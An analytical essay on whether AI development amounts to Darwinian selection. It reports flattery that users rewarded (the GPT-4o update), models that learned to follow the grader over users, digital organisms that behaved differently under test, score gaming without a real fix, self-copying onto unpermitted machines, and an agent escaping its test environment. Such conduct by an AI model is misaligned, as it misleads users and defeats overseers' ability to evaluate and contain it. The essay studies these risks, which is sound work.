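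Godfrey-Smith distinguishes paradigm Darwinian populations from marginal ones by their positions in a space with several dimensions. AI systems are far from the paradigm on at least three of these dimensions. Engineers make large changes at once, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. Useful features spread between unrelated systems. And people with some understanding of the results choose both what to try and what to keep.

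Sideways borrowing matters less than Boudry and Friederich suggest. It weakens selection among whole models, but a feature can still spread from one line to another, as Courtois's left-hand bell did among cornets. Their point about human choice is stronger. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that test AI systems are domesticated. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from having puppies. This selection involved variation, heredity and differences in fitness, and it made dogs tamer. If AI companies withdraw models that seem deceitful or power-hungry, selection should work against those traits too.

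Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI systems to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. But they add that intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

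They consider the objection that an AI system might understand how people select models and hide its real aims. They answer that a system would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For the process to be Darwinian, systems would have to gradually become more selfish and deceptive over many generations without their makers noticing and correcting it. They know of no good reason to expect that.

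This reply answers the concern about deception by a schemer, but it doesn't cover misleading behaviour that has no motive behind it. Selection can favour such behaviour from the start if evaluators can't always distinguish a good answer from one that merely looks good.

### Selected to be useful

Eric Drexler, who argued in 1989 that a self-copying machine could be unable to evolve, reached a conclusion much like Boudry and Friederich's. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argues that AI development does not reward individual systems for continuing to exist. Training selects the parameters, or weights, that reduce errors on a task. Researchers select the designs that learn efficiently and the training methods that give useful results.

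An animal that fails to keep itself alive stops passing on its genes, so all of its abilities evolved under that condition. An AI system can sit idle without decaying, and engineers can copy it, repair it or start it up only when they need it. Many products also combine dozens of models that run briefly for one task, so it is hard to say what would count as the surviving individual. Drexler therefore expects that AI systems will not, by default, have a built-in drive to survive.

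Drexler accepts that AI systems can still come to act to preserve themselves. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people who want to live and gain power, and can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) can also produce self-preserving behaviour, as can economic pressure on the companies that run AI. Drexler thinks developers can correct such tendencies more easily than a drive that shaped the whole system. His main worry is "evolution toward 'pleasing humans' with catastrophic consequences". Social media algorithms already give people what holds their attention, and have caused addiction and polarisation although they have no drive to survive.

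In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay as *The Resource Frame*, published in AI Prospects, and added an argument about the burden of proof. He argues that people who think capable AI is inherently dangerous must show that every sufficiently capable system will become a dangerous agent, while he needs to show only one way to build capable systems that people can steer. This is a fair reply to claims that danger is inevitable, but it doesn't predict what companies will build. Hendrycks's argument is about which designs spread, and a less steerable design could spread if it earns more, even though a safer one exists.

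### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. These correspond closely to Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral AI, but the two teams differ on how reassuring the breeder scenarios are.

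Farmers have bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that don't help an animal escape. But developers breed AI systems for intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that this could erode the gap in ability that lets people stay in control. An AI system also wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to harm them, since even the rabies virus, which has no mind, manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

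Imperfect control over copying also produces selection, because it favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose people try to delete an unwanted program that copies itself. Each round of deletion removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half the copies of a rare resistant variant, and the survivors then refill the population. The ratio of resistant to ordinary copies grows 50-fold per round, so a variant that starts as one copy in a million is in the majority after four rounds. If each round removed only 10% of the ordinary copies and 5% of the resistant ones, the variant would need about 256 rounds to reach a majority.

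Strong control therefore breeds resistance faster, but it can also eliminate a population before resistance appears if the population is small and has little time to multiply. For example, if only 1,000 copies exist, none is resistant, and they can't multiply between rounds, removing 99% each round leaves about ten after the first and probably none after the second.

Müller and colleagues recommend controls on replication and rules for handling variants of a model much as biologists handle genetic material. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

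### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry answered first in essays and then in a letter to PNAS. The Quillette version, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), welcomes the attention to evolution but argues that such a future is further off than the biologists suggest. Boudry gives the fullest version in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, named after the tale of a sorcerer's apprentice who can't stop an enchanted broom from fetching water.

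Boudry uses chess programs to show that a system can become more skilled without becoming harder to control. Developers have selected these programs for playing strength for decades, and they now beat every grandmaster but are still easy to control. The example is weaker evidence that systems that can write software, use the internet and hold conversations will stay controllable, because those abilities, unlike skill at chess, would help a system evade control.

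Müller and colleagues also argued that nobody is really in charge of breeding when thousands of people can download, alter and share a model. Boudry replies that people bred most crops and dogs this way. Many breeders with different tastes produce many kinds of dog, so scattered control might make it less likely that AI systems all become selfish. Some breeders will want systems for fraud or attacks, but in those cases the harm comes from human intentions.

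That last distinction matters more for assigning blame than for forecasting. A program bred to attract users' attention may spread widely whether or not one calls it selfish, even if no individual breeder wants the overall result. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that market competition could produce outcomes that none of the companies intended.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It keeps an archive of programs that write code. In each round it picks one, has a language model produce a modified version, and tests that version on programming problems. Over 80 rounds, the best program's success rate on a set of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. Müller and colleagues see such systems as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry counts this one as breeding, because people chose the tests and none of the programs copies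 itself outside the experiment. Boudry is right if the criterion is who controls reproduction, but the example also shows that cumulative selection can operate inside a process that people run.

In *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July, the biologists Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that regulators should plan for the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, because society could collapse. They add that people will increasingly have to judge complicated systems by their behaviour, because nobody can fully understand their inner workings. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or onto machines they had no permission to use. They grant that this ability did not come from evolution, and that evolving AI may be only at an early stage.

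In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also concedes that breeders of AI will probably see only surface traits and that this carries some risk, although dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He thinks some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or deliberate release, and that removing them completely would probably be very hard. He supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He wants obedient AI systems to hunt down feral ones.

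He also objects to the biologists' appeal to precaution, because refusing a technology can also do harm. One of his examples is that opposition to nuclear power kept more polluting fuels in use.

People still disagree about how close AI is to uncontrolled copying, and whether human selection will keep it tame until then. Readers of Boudry's essay cited an incident in which an agent built on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident suggests that control over where a system runs can fail, but it isn't evidence of evolution, which would require the escaped system to leave varied descendants that inherited its differences.

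Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a way to make the question testable. They would have regulators examine five properties of an AI system and the software around it:

- whether it can create new copies or instances by itself
- whether its instructions, memories or code persist from one version to the next
- whether anything changes them, such as retraining or self-modification
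- what determines which versions continue
- what access it has to the internet, computers or robots

Companies would keep records of each variant's ancestry, and certain findings would block a release. These questions are more useful than choosing between "breeder" and "ecosystem", because a system can meet some of the conditions without meeting others. For example, a chatbot that millions of people use may be under strong selection even though it never copies itself.

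### Programs that copy themselves

Some of the best evidence about uncontrolled selection comes from experiments more than thirty years old. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions whose only task was to copy itself, and released it into Tierra, a simulated computer in which copying sometimes went wrong. Programs competed for memory and processor time. When the memory filled, the system removed mostly the oldest programs.

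Ray set no goal beyond this, but parasites soon appeared. One kind, only 45 instructions long, had lost its copying instructions and used those of neighbouring programs instead. It multiplied quickly because it was shorter, until it became so common that it ran short of hosts. Resistant hosts then spread. "Hyperparasites" appeared later, which captured the processor time of parasites that tried to use them and used it to copy themselves.

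Exact copying would have prevented this, because Ray's original program would only have filled the memory with replicas. The experiment supports Müller and colleagues' claim that cheating and manipulation can arise in very simple systems. But it is clearly limited as a forecast, because Tierra's programs had nothing to do except multiply, and nobody wanted them for anything. Cheating worked because any program could run its neighbours' instructions, which encapsulation of the kind Miller and Drexler proposed would have blocked.

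Avida, the simulated world mentioned earlier, is closer to AI because researchers can reward programs for doing something useful. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami started each of 50 populations with a program that could copy itself but couldn't perform logical operations. They gave extra processor time to programs that performed any of nine such operations. The hardest, which compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they match, takes at least 19 instructions and brought the largest bonus.

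When researchers rewarded simpler operations as well as the hardest one, programs in 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest operation. When they rewarded only the hardest operation, none of another 50 populations evolved it. The successful programs built on simpler abilities that earlier rewards had preserved. Nobody designed the solutions, but the researchers' choice of rewards largely determined whether they appeared.

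*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes that Joel Lehman and colleagues published in 2020, describes how Ofria tried to keep mutations from making the programs copy faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed those that had sped up. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the population had come to consist of programs that copied slowly in the test and quickly outside it. Ofria finally succeeded by measuring the programs in the main population.

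These programs had no aims to conceal, so the anecdote counters the argument that deception requires selfishness. Selection removed programs that looked fast in the test, leaving slow programs and fast ones that only looked slow. The fast ones then outgrew the others. A breeder who judges by a test selects for passing the test, which may or may not go along with the trait the breeder wants.

Avida's populations ran for thousands of generations, but companies release new AI models only a few times a year, so selection among released models has had few rounds to build anything complex. It can still remove a model or make one more popular. If selection is producing complex traits in AI systems, it is more likely doing so during training, which can involve a great many rounds.

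### Traits that spread during training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a person, another model or a program that checks the answer scores the attempts. Training then changes the model's parameters to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Tendencies spread within a single model, and each round starts from the parameters that the last one left. Training doesn't copy the parameters exactly from one round to the next, because its purpose is to change them.

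In one idealised version, the share *p* of attempts that use a given strategy changes at the rate

p(r − R)

where *r* is the average reward for that strategy and *R* is the average for all attempts. Biologists use the same equation for competing types of organism, with fitness in place of reward. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the average, whatever the developers hoped the reward would encourage.

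Developers would like models to do what users want, but training rewards what the grader scores highly. The two usually agree, so a model that follows the grader looks just like one that serves the user. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, described a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader.

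All the versions came from one run, so differences in the original data or design can't explain the trend. The trend is consistent with training having selected for pleasing the grader. But later versions may just have been better at applying what they had been taught about the grader, which would make an existing tendency easier to see. The run also had no safety training, so it can't show how strong the tendency is in models that companies release.

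On 3 December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for such changes. Its central prediction is that if developers make training more varied without using more computing power, it will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simple count makes this plausible. Suppose a company runs a million graded attempts, divided equally among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward on at most 100,000 attempts, while a general strategy can earn it on all million. With a thousand kinds of task, the trick's maximum falls to 1,000, while the general strategy's stays at a million.

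The prediction is awkward for developers, who vary training partly to stop models from learning narrow tricks. But like seeking reward, doing what the user asked works across environments, as long as graders reward it. Varied training should therefore favor both strategies over narrow habits. Which of the two gains more depends on how often the grader's judgment differs from what the user wanted, and on which strategy the model already favors.

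These results weaken Boudry's claim in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He concludes that the model doesn't benefit from deception the way a moth's genes benefit from false eyespots. That may be true of a particular copy answering a particular question. But if a company uses people's reactions to train the next version, whatever won approval becomes more common, including answers that won it by misleading people.

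### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. The model praised poor ideas and, by OpenAI's account, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the update. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, and OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's usual evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no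 specific test for flattery among its release checks, and it released the update.

A bias too slight to notice in one answer can come to dominate a model's behaviour if training acts on it repeatedly. Suppose people approve of 75% of flattering answers and 70% of plain ones, and each round of training multiplies each style's share in proportion to its approval rate. If flattering answers start at 1% of the total, they make up more than half after 67 rounds and 99% after about 133. Real training is more complicated, and OpenAI did not use ratings alone.

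Both sides of the dispute can use this case. The model showed no sign of a drive to survive, and the harm came from pleasing people, the danger Drexler stressed later that year. The company also removed the update quickly, which Boudry could call domestication. But users' approval had favoured the flattering model twice, in training and in the trial before release, and the correction came only after many people had seen the result. It helped that the flattery was crude enough to become a public joke, because a subtler version could have passed the same evaluations without provoking complaints.

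Rising scores on safety tests are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Boudry notes that models score better on alignment tests than they used to, and quotes the commentator Will Rinehart's observation that competition has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Scores would rise if models were becoming safer, but they would also rise if selection favoured models that do well on the tests. To tell which is happening, developers need evidence that they didn't use for selection, such as behaviour in ordinary use or measurements of what happens inside a model.

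### When judges can be fooled

Kenneth Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models this problem, and its locking theorem describes when fitness will approach its maximum. In the model, a program whose computing depends on people's judgement can gain more computing by being capable or by deceiving the people who judge it. When deception adds to fitness on top of real capability, selection favours both.

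In a hypothetical population, four kinds of program start out equally common, and each produces only successors like itself. The two more capable kinds have a fitness of 2, and the two weaker kinds have a fitness of 1.5. One kind in each pair also deceives its judges, which adds 0.5 to its fitness if people judge it but nothing if an objective test is used.

| Program | Fitness with human judges | Share after 20 generations | Fitness with an objective test | Share after 20 generations |
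|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and deceptive | 2.5 | 97.7% | 2 | 49.8% |
| Capable and honest | 2 | 1.1% | 2 | 49.8% |
| Weaker and deceptive | 2 | 1.1% | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| Weaker and honest | 1.5 | 0.004% | 1.5 | 0.2% |

When people judge which programs to copy, an honest program does no better than a deceptive one that is worse at the job. The problem is hard to notice because the judges still choose capable programs. People get better programs in every generation, so they have little reason to suspect their own judgement.

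Harris's tentative remedy is to base reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. In the example, deception then no longer helps a program reproduce, but it doesn't disappear. Half the programs are deceptive at the start and half at the end, because the trait doesn't affect test results. Deception would decline only if it hurt performance, perhaps by using computing time that an honest program would spend on the task.

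Much of what people want is also hard to test objectively. A computer can check whether a program sorts a list correctly, but deciding whether advice was wise or a summary was fair takes judgement. A program can also score well without achieving what the score is meant to measure, even when no person assigns the score. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one program earned a perfect score on a measure of a particular fault without fixing the fault. The researchers discovered this by examining what the program had done, so human judgement was still needed.

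Harris identifies a further weakness, which arises when people's benefit from a program is related to its fitness but not fully determined by it. If there is a limit to how much harm any program can do, average benefit will approach the level that goes with maximum fitness. Without such a limit, the outcome can be catastrophic even if fitness rises as the theorem predicts. For example, if 999 programs in 1,000 each do 10 units of good and the remaining one does a million units of harm, the average is a loss of about 990 units per program. If later generations make the harmful programs ten times rarer but each a hundred times more harmful, the average loss grows about tenfold, even though nearly all the programs do good.

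Testing helps least with rare, disastrous failures, as Müller and colleagues also warn. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, and its makers test it 10,000 times, they have about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. They would probably miss it and copy the system exactly, including the flaw. At a billion uses a day, the copies would fail about a thousand times daily.
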